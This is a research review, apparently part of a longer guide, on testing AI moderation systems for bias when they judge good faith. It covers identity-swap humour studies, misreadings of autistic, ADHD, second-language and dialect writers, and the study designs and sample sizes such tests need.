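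### The identity-swap test

Accuracy figures don't show which cues a system uses. A tester can check whether it uses identity by keeping the words fixed, changing who is speaking to whom, and seeing whether the system infers a different intent. ORES's developers checked for bias against anonymous editors in much the same way.

*Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (Kim, Son and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to jokes. The researchers told a model that one kind of person had told a joke to another, then swapped the two. The model had to call the speaker's intention benign, malicious or uncertain. They ran every combination three times and shuffled the answer options in case a model favoured whichever came first.

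The researchers tested one set of 400 jokes that mentioned no identity and another set from a collection of 737 jokes that disparaged a group. They used the second set only when neither the speaker nor the listener belonged to the disparaged group.

The researchers scored a benign answer as −1, an uncertain one as 0 and a malicious one as +1. For each pair of identities, they subtracted the average score in one direction from the average score in the other. A result of zero means the swap made no difference overall, and the largest possible difference is 2.

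The widest gap was between able-bodied and physically disabled people. In the table, a positive number for this pair means the model judged able-bodied speakers more harshly. The averages for all pairs don't account for which group the model judged more harshly.

| | Claude 3.5 Haiku | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Reasoner | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Grok 4 Fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Able-bodied and disabled, no identity in joke | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
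| Able-bodied and disabled, joke about another group | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.74 |
| All pairs, no identity in joke | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| All pairs, joke about another group | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

For jokes that mentioned no identity, the average difference for this pair across the five models was 0.50. The models inferred malice in 46.2% of cases when an able-bodied person told the joke to a disabled person, and in 21.4% of cases when the roles were reversed. However, this pair is an extreme case, with differences for these jokes roughly four times the average for all pairs.

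The study tested judgments of intent, so it is more relevant to judging good faith than research on lie detection is. But its findings about jokes may not apply to arguments or to newer models.

### When should the speaker's identity matter?

Treating both directions alike isn't always right, because power can affect what words mean. A joke about wheelchairs may be friendly from one wheelchair user to another and cruel from a stranger who can walk. Kim and colleagues accept this. They argue that a fair model should avoid confident judgments when it has little evidence, not that it should treat every speaker identically. The models could answer "uncertain" but rarely did, even though they had only the joke and a label for each person.

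The jokes that mention no identity are the strongest evidence that the models went wrong, because they contain nothing about disability that the speaker's position could change the meaning of. But a quarter of these jokes were in an aggressive style, and a taunt can be worse when it comes from someone with more power. The prompt also mentioned little besides the two identities, which may have suggested that they were relevant.

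The models inferred malice in 73.1% of cases when a White person told a Black person a joke about Chinese people, compared with 44.3% when the Black person told it. This result is harder to interpret, even though neither person was the target, because some people would say that the White speaker still had more power than the group being mocked.

Separating harm from motive helps in disputes about evidence. Suppose a man asks a woman for proof that she has experienced sexism. Claeys's argument suggests that the question may harm her more than it would harm someone whom people usually believe. A moderator can consider that when deciding whether to stop the questions. But the greater harm doesn't show that the man is insincere, and a system that infers bad faith from his sex would be penalising him for what other men have done.

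### Testing a system before using it

An operator can run the following tests with about 200 comments from the forum. The set should include polite requests for sources, blunt objections and comments that moderators have found hard to judge. The tester first runs every comment twice unchanged, to see how often the verdict changes by chance, then makes one change at a time.

| Test | Example | Result to look for |
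|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | "Do you have a source for that?" becomes "Could you tell me where that comes from?" | About the same score |
| Identity swap | A new member questions a long-standing one, then the reverse | About the same score |
| Prompt wording | "Is this good faith, bad faith or impossible to tell?" becomes "This user may be trolling. Are they?" | Comments stay in about the same order |
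| Added context | The asker has already received the study and ignored it | A higher bad-faith score |

A person should check that each paraphrase keeps the original meaning. Some paraphrases should change only the politeness, and others only the grammar or length. Rewording can greatly affect a classifier's judgment. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) found that a language model could usually get lies past a lie classifier by rewriting them.

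For an identity swap, the tester should change details that the system will actually see, such as usernames, biographies and account age. One biography might mention autism, because observers can mistake an autistic speaker's manner for deception. Profile pictures are best left out. Lehr, Lothe and Banaji (2026) found that GPT-4o inferred trustworthiness from people's faces and made similar judgments about the faces of other primates (*Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases*).

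The direction of the changes matters as well as their number. Suppose that presenting the author as a new member changes 30 of 200 verdicts from good to bad faith and 10 from bad to good. The rate of bad-faith verdicts then rises by 10 percentage points. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Ten changes in each direction would suggest that the system is unstable, but not that it is biased against newcomers.

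**Prompt wording.** Suspicious wording in the prompt may raise every score without changing the order of the comments. The operator can correct for this by raising the threshold. A change in the order is more serious, because the wording has then changed which people look dishonest. This test needs scores because an operator can't distinguish the two problems from yes-or-no verdicts.

In the added-context test, the tester puts the same third request for a source into three threads. In the first, nobody has answered. In the second, someone has linked to a newspaper article, and the asker explains that they want the study behind it. In the third, someone has linked to the study, and the asker repeats the question without mentioning it. Only the third thread should noticeably raise the score. Operators need this test because a program that gave every comment the same score would pass the other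 three tests.

Context can also reduce bias. *Debiasing Large Language Models toward Social Factors in Online Behavior Analytics* (2026) studied how three open models explained behaviour on social media, which people can attribute to someone's character or to their situation. Adding information about a message's context and goal improved the models' performance and reduced their bias. A forum can supply the context but not the goal, which the system is supposed to work out.

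A system that passes all four tests may still rely on cues that nobody thought to vary. A more direct check is to run a practice forum where the operator asks some volunteers to find out whether a claim is true and others to waste their partner's time while appearing curious. Because the operator assigns the motives, the labels don't depend on anyone's impression, although some volunteers may not follow their instructions and real sealions may be more skilled. The most informative comments are those that volunteers from both groups word almost identically. If the system can't tell which group wrote them, even with the whole thread, it should answer "cannot tell".

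## Testing on literal-minded and neurodivergent writers

The identity-swap test keeps the words the same and changes who seems to have written them, so it can't show whether a system misjudges people who write differently. A system could pass the test perfectly and still repeatedly flag an autistic user by mistake, even if that user has never mentioned autism on the forum. Checking for this requires running the system on comments by people whom others often misread.

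No published study appears to have tested AI judgments of good faith on writing by autistic people or people with ADHD. The closest studies tested whether people believe autistic speakers, whether models detect prejudice against autistic people, and whether software misclassifies autistic people's writing as AI-generated.

### Traits that can look like bad faith

Haroon, Toumanios and colleagues (2025), in *NeuroBridge*, describe autistic communication as often direct and literal, with few social cues. Chambers and Kelley (2026), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, note that diagnostic guides list "formal", "repetitive" and "pedantic" language as signs for clinicians to look for. The table shows how such traits might appear in the thread about speed limits.

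| Trait | Example | What others may suspect | What the writer may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directness | "Your plan will not work." | Hostility | A neutral opinion |
| Literal reading | Asked "Can you really not see why 20 is safer?", answers "No." | Provocation | A truthful answer to the question |
| Precise correction | "The study covered 14 streets, not 15." | Derailing | The number should be right |
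| Repeated questions | "Do you have a source for that?", for the third time | Sealioning | Nobody has answered the question yet |
| Few softening phrases | "Source?" | A dismissive demand | A short way to ask |

Haroon and colleagues cite earlier research in which autistic people said others on public forums reacted harshly, finding them rude when they meant to be factual. They also stress that not every autistic person has these traits. Many people who aren't autistic share them, including some lawyers and engineers and people typing on phones. A system should therefore stop treating these traits as evidence of a hidden aim. It doesn't need to work out who is autistic, and it shouldn't try.

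People with ADHD may have different problems. Someone who replies after reading half a comment can seem to be ignoring the answer in the other half. Someone who jumps to a related subject can seem to be derailing the thread.

### Misunderstanding in both directions

The autistic researcher Damian Milton proposed the double empathy problem to explain failed conversations between autistic and non-autistic people. Blackhurst, Warmelink and colleagues (2024), in *The Brunswik Lens Model*, summarise it as a breakdown of mutual understanding between people who experience the world differently. Psychologists had long explained these failures by what autistic people lack.

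Some evidence supports it. Chambers and Kelley cite a finding that autistic people without a language impairment communicate with one another as effectively as non-autistic people do. *Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (Park, Beltran and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which non-autistic people struggled to interpret autistic people's facial expressions and mental states.

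Suppose someone asks twice for the source of a claim, and the second reply is "It was in the paper, honestly." The person replying means "please drop this", but the person asking misses the hint. The person replying has also misunderstood, because the question was about the study, not the newspaper. Although both misread each other, only the person asking risks being labeled as arguing in bad faith.

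The risk is unequal because non-autistic people are the majority and will usually make up most of a forum's moderators and labellers. Blackhurst and colleagues point out that most non-autistic people have had far less contact with autistic people than with one another. A classifier trained on their labels would learn how non-autistic people misread autistic people, but not the reverse.

### Truthful speakers whom others disbelieve

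The best-known experiment on autistic people's credibility used video. Lim, Young and Brewer (2021), in *Autistic Adults May Be Erroneously Perceived as Deceptive and Lacking Credibility*, left volunteers in a room with an envelope that supposedly held $20. The volunteers knew that viewers would suspect them of taking it. None took it, and all truthfully denied doing so in a filmed interview. The final set of videos featured 30 autistic and 29 non-autistic speakers.

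Each of 1,410 online raters then watched one video. About half of them (713) rated how deceptive the speaker seemed, on a scale from 2 to 12, and the others rated credibility. On average, autistic speakers were rated 0.86 points higher for deception (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 1.33). That gap is modest on a ten-point range, but it was unwarranted because every speaker was telling the truth.

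Lim and colleagues expected behaviours such as looking away, fidgeting or taking figures of speech literally to explain the gap, but none of the behaviours they measured did. When raters gave their reasons, 28% mentioned averted eyes and only two people mentioned literal interpretation. Speakers who were worse at the give-and-take of conversation seemed slightly less deceptive.

Readers of a written comment can't see the writer avert their eyes, so the gap might shrink or disappear in text. But nobody knows what the raters were reacting to, so removing the video might not remove the gap. Differences in education or background may also have contributed, because all the non-autistic speakers were university students, while the autistic speakers came from a research database and a psychology practice.

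Prior suspicion may affect how credible autistic people seem. Lim and colleagues contrast their result with an earlier study in which mock jurors found autistic and non-autistic witnesses equally credible. Those witnesses were describing a simulated first-aid event, and the jurors had no particular reason to doubt them. A prompt such as "This user may be trolling. Are they?" gives a model a reason for doubt that those jurors didn't have.

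Extra suspicion of autistic people could be justified only if they deceived others more often, and the available evidence doesn't suggest that. In *Autistic adults’ inclination to lie in everyday situations*, Bagnall, Russell and colleagues (2023) gave a questionnaire to 41 autistic and 41 non-autistic adults. On a scale from 14 to 98, where higher scores mean more willingness to lie, the autistic group averaged 35.3 and the non-autistic group 38.4, adjusted for age. A difference that small could easily be chance. The scores are self-reported, and the study was too small to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

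Blackhurst and colleagues describe a computer game in which players could win a prize by deceiving an opponent. Autistic adults chose to deceive as often as others did. Blackhurst and colleagues found no comparable study of face-to-face lying by choice. The belief that autistic people cannot lie therefore has as little support as the suspicion that they lie more, and a forum shouldn't build either into its rules.

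### Models that react to words

The closest thing to a moderation test in AI research is a study of ableism, or prejudice against disabled people. *AUTALIC* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2024) collected 2,400 sentences about autism from Reddit, along with neighbouring sentences for context. Three trained annotators and four small language models, now several generations old, labelled each sentence for ableism. Agreement among the annotators was low (kappa of 0.25), so many of the sentences have no settled answer.

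The clearest errors are in sentences on which all the annotators agreed. Among the sentences where the models disagreed with unanimous annotators, Llama 3 flagged 42 as ableist that no annotator had flagged. Of these, 29 came from discussions within the autistic community, and 34 contained negative words such as "burden" or "stupid". One writer had described the view that autistic people are "broken" in order to reject it. Rizvi and colleagues selected these cases because the models disagreed with people, so the 42 mistakes can't be turned into an error rate.

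Training BERT, an older language model, on the annotators' labels raised its F1 score from 0.43 to 0.90, though the model still produced many false positives, according to the paper.

A follow-up paper, *Beyond Keywords* (Rizvi, Strickland and colleagues, 2025), compared the reasons that people and four small models gave for their labels. People considered who was speaking and why, while the models mostly relied on keywords. The models often labelled the word "aspie" ableist even when writers used it for themselves, and giving them examples labelled by people did little to change this. One writer compared talking to non-autistic people to playing chess with a colour they couldn't see. Only one of the four models recognised this as a figure of speech, and another interpreted it too literally, as a comparison between autism and invisibility.

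Communities also change which words they reclaim, so a list of exceptions soon goes out of date. *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI* (2025) recommends that dataset builders keep bringing in the community's current views.

The newest study in the series, *Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (Rizvi, Rizvi and colleagues, 2026), comes closest to testing judgments of good faith. Two autistic adults explained how they read 15 disputed sentences, including "Was autism speak good back in the day". They recognised this as a sincere question about the history of Autism Speaks, an organisation that many autistic people criticise. Most of the models labelled the question anti-autistic, and one misread it as being about how autistic people talk.

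When a sentence was ambiguous, the annotators weighed several readings without settling on a label, whereas most models chose a label anyway. The test used 15 sentences and two annotators, so this is only a lead for further research. But the same tendency in an AI judging good faith could lead to its most serious mistake, confidently accusing someone who asked an honest question.

All of these studies tested judgments about whether a sentence was prejudiced, rather than whether its author was arguing honestly. A model judging good faith might react to "wrong" or "source" as these models reacted to "burden", but nobody has checked. Larger and newer models may also do better.

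Disabled people face a related problem when they defend themselves. *Ignorance is Not Bliss* (2025) cites research in which disabled users said platforms had penalised them for replying to trolls. An AI system that judges the reply without seeing the trolling would make the same mistake.

### Writing that a detector mistakes for AI's

Chambers and Kelley studied a different accusation, that a person's writing is not their own. They had heard many stories of autistic people whose teachers or colleagues wrongly accused them of using AI, including a professor accused over ordinary emails. To check, they ran 59,947 Reddit posts through a detector OpenAI released in 2019. Some came from 13 autism forums and the rest from 12 general forums with a similar style of post.

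The detector flagged 1.9% of posts from the autism forums and 1.5% of the other posts. It flagged shorter posts more often, and posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, so Chambers and Kelley repeated the test on posts cut to 300 words. The rates were then 1.7% and 1.2%. After they adjusted for features such as sentence length, the odds of a flag were about 50% higher for posts from the autism forums.

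The gap amounts to about five extra flags per 1,000 posts. The researchers inferred who was autistic from the forum, so some posters in the first group weren't autistic and some in the second were. Such mixing usually hides part of a real difference. But the two groups also wrote about different subjects, and the detector may have reacted to those. Some posters may also have used AI to write. Chambers and Kelley say a better study would confirm who is autistic and match the topics more closely.

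A 2019 detector is a poor guide to how current systems behave, but the result matters here because the detector, like a judge of good faith, inferred something about writers from their style. Such errors are usually explained by detectors' tendency to flag predictable text. That doesn't explain these errors, because the posts from the autism forums were no more predictable than the others. An operator therefore can't rule out bias by checking one or two features of the writing and has to measure error rates directly.

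### Why simulated writers are not enough

Having a language model write the test comments "as an autistic person" would be cheaper, but a 2026 study by Rizvi and colleagues suggests that this would mostly test stereotypes. They asked ten models to rewrite Reddit sentences, first as an autistic person addressing other autistic people and then as a non-autistic person addressing other non-autistic people. One model often produced only a heading for the autistic version, although it could write the non-autistic version. Another invented events that weren't in the original. Most models produced nearly the same text for both.

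Park and colleagues also used simulation, but to study the model's own assumptions. They used GPT-4o-mini to simulate four students working on a group assignment, one of them described as autistic. Over 120 runs, the non-autistic agents reported difficulties in 58% of conversations with the autistic agent and 43% of conversations with each other.

All the agents knew which one was autistic, so the gap shows what the model associates with the label, not how it would read an autistic person's writing. The statistical test also treated 1,336 answers as independent when they came from only 120 runs, which probably made the result look more certain than it was. Still, the agents' comments consistently described the autistic agent as someone who needed patience and help, and made the others responsible for providing it. The model attributed most of the trouble to the autistic agent, whereas the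 double empathy problem predicts trouble on both sides.

Research on ADHD has the same limitation. *LLM-Based Educational Simulation* (2026) had three language models rate ADHD traits in descriptions of simulated students. Their ratings often agreed closely, but agreement about invented students doesn't show that the models can interpret real ones. *Gender Associations in LLM-Mediated ADHD Self-Diagnosis* (2026) examines whether models associate ADHD with men or women, a question about diagnosis rather than writing.

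### Showing more than one reading

A system can help a reader without deciding what the writer meant. NeuroBridge lets non-autistic people practise talking with an AI character who is direct and takes language literally. The user drafts a message, and the system offers three versions of it. If the user picks an ambiguous one, the character asks what they meant. The system then explains how someone could read the message in two ways and suggests clearer wording.

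One of its examples is "I don't like your idea at all", which could be a neutral opinion or harsh criticism. Another is "Can you open the window?", which a literal reader could answer with "Yes" without opening the window. Three autistic advisers tested the system during its development. They recommended that the character ask "Do you mean X or Y?" instead of guessing, because that was closer to how they handle uncertainty.

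Twelve non-autistic people who tried NeuroBridge gave an average rating of 5.8 out of 7 to the statement that it helped them recognise differences in communication style. Haroon and colleagues didn't test whether the participants understood real autistic people any better afterwards. Most participants also accepted the AI character as an accurate portrayal of autism, although some had little experience to compare it with. A tool like this could spread a stereotype as easily as an accurate picture.

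A forum could use the same method without the character. The system could show a moderator the possible meanings of a message instead of a bad-faith score of 0.83. For example, it could write, "This may be a third request for the same source, or a request for the study behind the newspaper article." The moderator could then ask the user which it is. Haroon and colleagues also kept the word "autism" out of their prompts to avoid triggering the model's stereotypes. A forum could do the same, since the moderator's question is useful whoever the user is.

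### Designing the missing test

The test needs honest comments from autistic and non-autistic people, so that any bad-faith label on them is an error. The practice forum described earlier can supply these comments. Most volunteers in each group would get the honest task, and a few would get the time-wasting one so that a system that never flags anyone can't pass.

All the writers should agree in advance to the use of their comments. Chambers and Kelley describe researchers who trained software to identify autistic people from their tweets and later deleted the models and data, partly because the people who wrote the tweets had never explicitly consented. Someone could use a labelled collection of autistic people's comments to train the same kind of software, so the organisers should limit who can see the collection.

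The autistic writers and the comparison group should discuss the same topics and be similar in age, education and first language. The organisers should record whether each autistic writer has a formal diagnosis, and report the results with and without the undiagnosed writers. They should also screen the comparison group for autism, since some people in it may be autistic without knowing. Writers with ADHD need a separate group, because combining them with autistic writers could hide a problem that affects only one of the two.

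Testers should remove names and any mention of a diagnosis before giving the comments to the system, but they should not change the wording. Correcting the grammar or adding a "please" would erase what the test is meant to measure. The main analysis should also keep the comments at their original length, because real users will write at their natural length. A second analysis using comments of equal length, like the one Chambers and Kelley ran, can show whether length explains a gap.

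Autistic and non-autistic raters should read the same threads without knowing who wrote them. Their verdicts help explain the system's errors. The false positive rates in this table are made up to show what the double empathy problem would predict.

| Honest comments by | Non-autistic raters | Autistic raters | AI system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autistic writers | 27% | 16% | 27% |
| Non-autistic writers | 18% | 25% | 18% |

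If autistic and non-autistic raters each misread the other group's writing more often than their own group's, and the system makes the same errors as the non-autistic raters, that would suggest the system learned from people like them. Labels from autistic people might then help. If both groups of raters flag autistic writers more often, the definition of bad faith is a more likely cause, perhaps because it counts bluntness as a sign.

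### How many writers the test needs

Suppose the system wrongly flags 18% of honest comments by non-autistic writers, about the rate that ChatGPT had in the Maryland study, and 27% of those by autistic writers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this gap at the usual 5% significance level, the number of honest comments needed from each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.18 × 0.82 + 0.27 × 0.73) / (0.27 − 0.18)² ≈ 334

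In this formula, 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance of detecting the gap. With only 50 comments from each group, the test would miss the gap about four times in five, so a vendor's report of "no significant difference" from a test of that size is weak evidence that the gap doesn't exist.

The formula assumes that every comment comes from a different person. When each writer contributes several, the system's errors on one writer's comments tend to be correlated, so the required number of comments has to be multiplied by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*, where *m* is the number of comments per writer and *ρ* is the correlation between errors on two comments by the same writer. In the earlier example, where the system misread a quarter of honest users far more often than the rest, *ρ* would be about 0.30.

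| Comments per writer | Honest comments per group | Writers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 334 | 334 |
| 5 | 735 | 147 |
| 10 | 1,236 | 124 |
| 20 | 2,238 | 112 |

Asking each person for more comments soon stops helping. At this level of correlation, the test needs at least 100 writers per group, no matter how many comments each one writes. Ten comments each from about 125 people seems a reasonable compromise.

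Detecting smaller gaps takes more people. If being autistic raised the odds of a false flag by 50%, as posting in an autism forum did in the AI-detector study, a false-flag rate of 18% would rise to about 25%. Detecting that increase would take about 570 comments per group, even if each came from a different writer. The report should therefore give a confidence interval for the gap as well as say whether it is statistically significant. With 334 independent comments per group and observed rates of 18% and 27%, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 3 to 15 percentage points.

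### Should people have to disclose a diagnosis?

If the test finds a gap, one apparent remedy is to set a higher threshold for autistic users. They would then have to disclose their diagnosis to the system to be judged fairly.

There is some evidence that disclosing autism helps. After the first round of ratings, Lim and colleagues asked the raters to judge the same speaker again, supposing that the person was autistic. The gap in perceived deception between autistic and non-autistic speakers fell from 0.86 points to 0.20, a difference that could be chance, although autistic speakers still scored lower for competence. The raters were told this about every speaker, including those who weren't autistic, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when only autistic people disclose. It does suggest that a forum may be able to remove the unfair difference without anyone disclosing anything, by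 reminding readers of an innocent explanation for everybody's manner.

Models may respond with stereotypes when a user discloses being neurodivergent. *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026) examines how models' advice changes when a user mentions being autistic. Some autistic participants found the adapted advice more specific and useful, while others thought it portrayed autism shallowly, for example by assuming that autistic people lack social competence. *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (2026) audits similar changes and considers whether the answers encourage "masking", or hiding one's neurodivergent traits. A moderation message telling an autistic user to sound friendlier would encourage masking. Both papers study how models answer users rather than how they judge them, but in the humour study, models also judged a speaker's intent differently when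 the prompt said that the speaker was disabled.

Many neurodivergent people have no diagnosis to disclose. Chambers and Kelley cite an estimate that 80% of autistic women had no diagnosis by age 18. Others have good reasons to keep a diagnosis private in a thread where someone may use it to hurt them. Someone who is sealioning could also claim to be autistic, and a forum that asked for proof would be collecting medical records just to moderate an argument.

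Requiring disclosure would also put all the work on the person being misread. If each side misunderstands the other, readers and system builders should share that work. The rule suggested earlier, that a system should apply a bad-faith label only when the user has ignored an answer, would apply to everyone and require no diagnosis.

People who want to explain themselves should still be able to, and they can do so without naming a condition. A profile note might read, "I take questions literally. If you want me to stop, please tell me plainly." Anyone can write such a note, and a moderator who reads it knows what to do next. It doesn't excuse someone who carries on after a plain request to stop. But the system has to work for people who write no note, so an operator should judge it by its false positive rate for autistic writers who have disclosed nothing, since most autistic writers it assesses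 won't have disclosed anything.

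## Testing across cultures, dialects and second languages

People learn how to sound sincere from the community they grow up in, and the rules differ between communities. When someone follows one community's rules and a reader judges the message by another's, linguists call this pragmatic failure. Pragmatics is the study of how people convey and infer meaning beyond the literal words.

Suppose someone in the speed-limit thread asks for the study, and the other person replies, "It may be possible to find it." Where she grew up, that is a polite no. The asker takes it as a promise, waits a day and asks again. He now thinks she is stalling, and she thinks he is ignoring her answer. The cautious rule suggested earlier, which allows a bad-faith label only when someone has ignored an answer, could still go wrong here because they disagree about whether she gave one.

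### Taarof

Taarof is a Persian system of ritual politeness in which people often don't mean their words literally. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may say, "Be my guest this time." Custom requires the passenger to insist on paying. A foreigner who thanks the driver and leaves has accepted an offer the driver didn't mean. But the driver wasn't being dishonest, since another Iranian would have known what he meant.

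Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025), in *We Politely Insist*, tested whether language models understand taarof. They assembled 450 role-play scenarios, many of them variations generated by GPT-4, and had native speakers check them. In each scenario, the model had to reply as one of the characters, such as a passenger. About 70% of the scenarios called for taarof, and in the rest it would have been out of place. GPT-4 then compared each reply with the expected behaviour. In a check of 50 replies, its verdicts matched human ones 94% of the time. The researchers also gave 30 scenarios to 33 people, in three groups of 11. One group was heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from their family while living elsewhere.

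| | Correct when taarof was expected | Correct when it was out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five language models | 34% to 42% | 76% to 93% |

The models, now old, included GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3. They did about as well as people with no Iranian background. Their scores rose sharply when the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian. DeepSeek V3 went from 36.6% to 68.6% where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The models evidently had more information about taarof than they used in English, which is a problem for an English-language forum with Iranian members.

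A politeness score would have missed the errors. A standard classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but when taarof was expected, only 41.7% of its replies followed the custom.

The results most relevant to judging good faith come from the non-Iranian participants, some of whom avoided the customary reply because it would have felt rude or insincere to them. When a host in one scenario said, "I won't take no for an answer," one participant replied, "Excuse me? I said no!", mistaking a ritual of hospitality for aggression. A moderator or model could make the same mistake about someone who politely insists in an argument.

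### "Quite concerned" and "It is possible"

People who share a language can also misread each other. Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025), in *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, asked 49 British and American people how strong they found phrases such as "quite difficult" and "very helpful". "Quite" weakened a statement more for British participants than for Americans, mainly with negative words such as "concerned". A British user who writes "I'm quite concerned about that source" may therefore mean something milder than an American reader thinks.

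The researchers then replaced the conversation with a narrator's description of the situation, so that nobody had a reason to be polite. The difference over "very" disappeared, but the difference over "quite" remained. This suggests that the gap is partly because the two groups understand "quite" differently, not just because they differ in how polite they try to be. Telling a model that British people are polite wouldn't correct for that difference in meaning.

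*Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) gives the example of an employee who is asked whether a report will be ready by 5 p.m. An American who can't finish it might say "No", while a Japanese colleague might signal hesitation by replying "It is possible". Translated literally, that reply sounds like agreement, so when the report doesn't arrive, the American may think the colleague was dishonest. Japanese employees, in turn, may find Americans too blunt.

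All three studies tested models on politeness and meaning, but none tested them on judging sincerity. Still, a judge has to work out what someone meant before deciding whether they were sincere, and these studies show how easily a model can get the meaning wrong. In the definition of good faith, "meaning what one says" therefore has to refer to the meaning the speaker expects listeners to understand.

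### People who use a second language

Research on lie detection comes closer to testing how people judge sincerity. In *Detecting Deception in Second-Language Speakers*, Da Silva and Leach (2013) showed 51 students video clips of 30 people who were lying or telling the truth. The students tended to believe native speakers and disbelieve second-language speakers. *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods* suggests that stereotypes about accents may be responsible. If so, the bias might be weaker in writing.

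Written text can also mislead. Liars often give short, simple accounts with little detail, but honest people with a limited vocabulary may do the same. Dando, Taylor and Sandham (2023), in *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, interviewed 88 Hindi speakers, half of them in English, and 48 British people. In every group, liars' accounts were poorer and less plausible than truth-tellers', but the size and pattern of the differences varied enough with culture and language to mislead an interviewer. The researchers still recommend treating an account with little detail as a warning sign in any language. That may suit a detective, who can ask more questions, but a forum that applied the advice automatically would often flag people who are still learning the language.

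The best evidence about writing comes from a study of Japanese emails, *Human-LLM Alignment in Language Attitudes Toward Non-Native Japanese* (Orita, Ogawa and Kawahara, 2026). In the emails, learners of Japanese asked for a recommendation letter, asked for more time or declined a request. Native speakers rewrote each email, keeping the content the same. More than 1,500 native speakers then each read one email and rated its writer from 1 to 5, without knowing who had written it. Six language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then rated 145 pairs of emails.

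People rated the learners 1.11 points lower for fluency, 0.57 points lower for intelligence, competence and education, and 0.49 points lower on a scale that combined "approachable", "trustworthy" and "considerate". All six models also rated the learners lower on all three scales. On the scale that included trustworthiness, the largest model penalty was 0.38 points, smaller than the human one. The study doesn't report trustworthiness separately, so learners may have lost those points mainly for seeming less approachable. The native versions may also have been slightly more courteous.

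Human raters treated learners alike whatever their first language, but every model scored groups such as Chinese and French speakers differently. An audit that puts all second-language writers in one group could therefore miss a penalty that affects only some of them.

A different experiment found no loss of trust. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy*, had AI agents play Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify who is secretly working against them. They saved 30 games at various points and replayed them with one player's messages reworded. Neither simpler vocabulary and grammar nor blunter phrasing changed how much the other agents trusted that player. For simpler language, the estimated effect was within about 0.03 points of zero on a 10-point scale.

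Several differences could explain why the two studies disagree. Li and colleagues kept the simpler messages grammatical, whereas real learners make mistakes. Their agents also had plenty of other evidence, such as votes and claims about roles, while Orita and colleagues asked for an impression based on a single email. All the agents used one model, DeepSeek, and other models might behave differently. If the extra evidence explains the disagreement, giving a judge the whole thread should help second-language writers.

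### False accusations of using AI

Like autistic writers, second-language writers have faced false accusations of using AI. Liang and colleagues reported in 2023 that AI-text detectors often flagged essays that people had written for TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. Many detectors relied on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the next word. AI text tends to be predictable, and so does the writing of people with a limited vocabulary. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) describes how the researchers tested this explanation by having ChatGPT make the essays' word choice sound more native.

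*Different Time, Different Language* (2026) found that essays by non-native speakers of Czech were on average less predictable than essays by native speakers. A detector that treats predictable text as suspicious is therefore unlikely to put learners of Czech at the same disadvantage as learners of English. An operator can't assume that test results in English, whether or not they show bias, apply to other languages.

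### Dialect bias

In 2019, Sap and colleagues found that classifiers trained on widely used hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and vocabulary, as they were to label other tweets offensive. Part of the problem came from the people who had labelled the data. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them which dialect it was probably in. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) summarise this work in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* and point out that developers have more data for English than for any other language. More data alone is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

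Newer tests show that language models still have a similar bias. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard American English version with the same intent. Three models rated the tweets for 12 traits and gave the African American English versions higher scores for rudeness and aggression and lower ones for politeness and intelligence.

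When the models rated each tweet separately, most of the differences were small or moderate. They generally grew when the models saw both versions together, by about half on average for DeepSeek V3. This matters for a forum that asks a model to rank replies, because ranking means comparing them.

Models can also miss friendliness. According to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), GPT-4o mini failed to recognise joy about four times as often in texts with many features of African American English as in other texts. A forum using such a model might mistake a joke between friends for an attempt to provoke.

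In *Policy Over Purpose*, Chance and Chang (2026) tested how AI systems judge slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed. Members of those communities labeled 300 posts, and the study compared their labels with the verdicts of four moderation systems and four general-purpose models. No system reliably matched the community's labels, and all made the most mistakes on language reclaimed by Black people. The study included Perspective, a scoring service that is about to close, as an older point of comparison. Moving from Perspective to a language model won't necessarily remove the problem, because the newer models were unreliable too.

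These studies tested rudeness, emotion and hostility, and most of the models they used are no longer current. The nearest test of openness to reasons is *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025), which examined whether models associate dialect writers with six traits, including "close-minded". *Comparing Implicit and Explicit Language Attitudes toward the Dutch multiethnolect Straattaal* (2026) reports that models generally linked dialect speakers with negative traits such as carelessness and lack of education. If a model also associates dialect speakers with close-mindedness, it is prejudiced about their openness to reasons, which is half of what good faith means.

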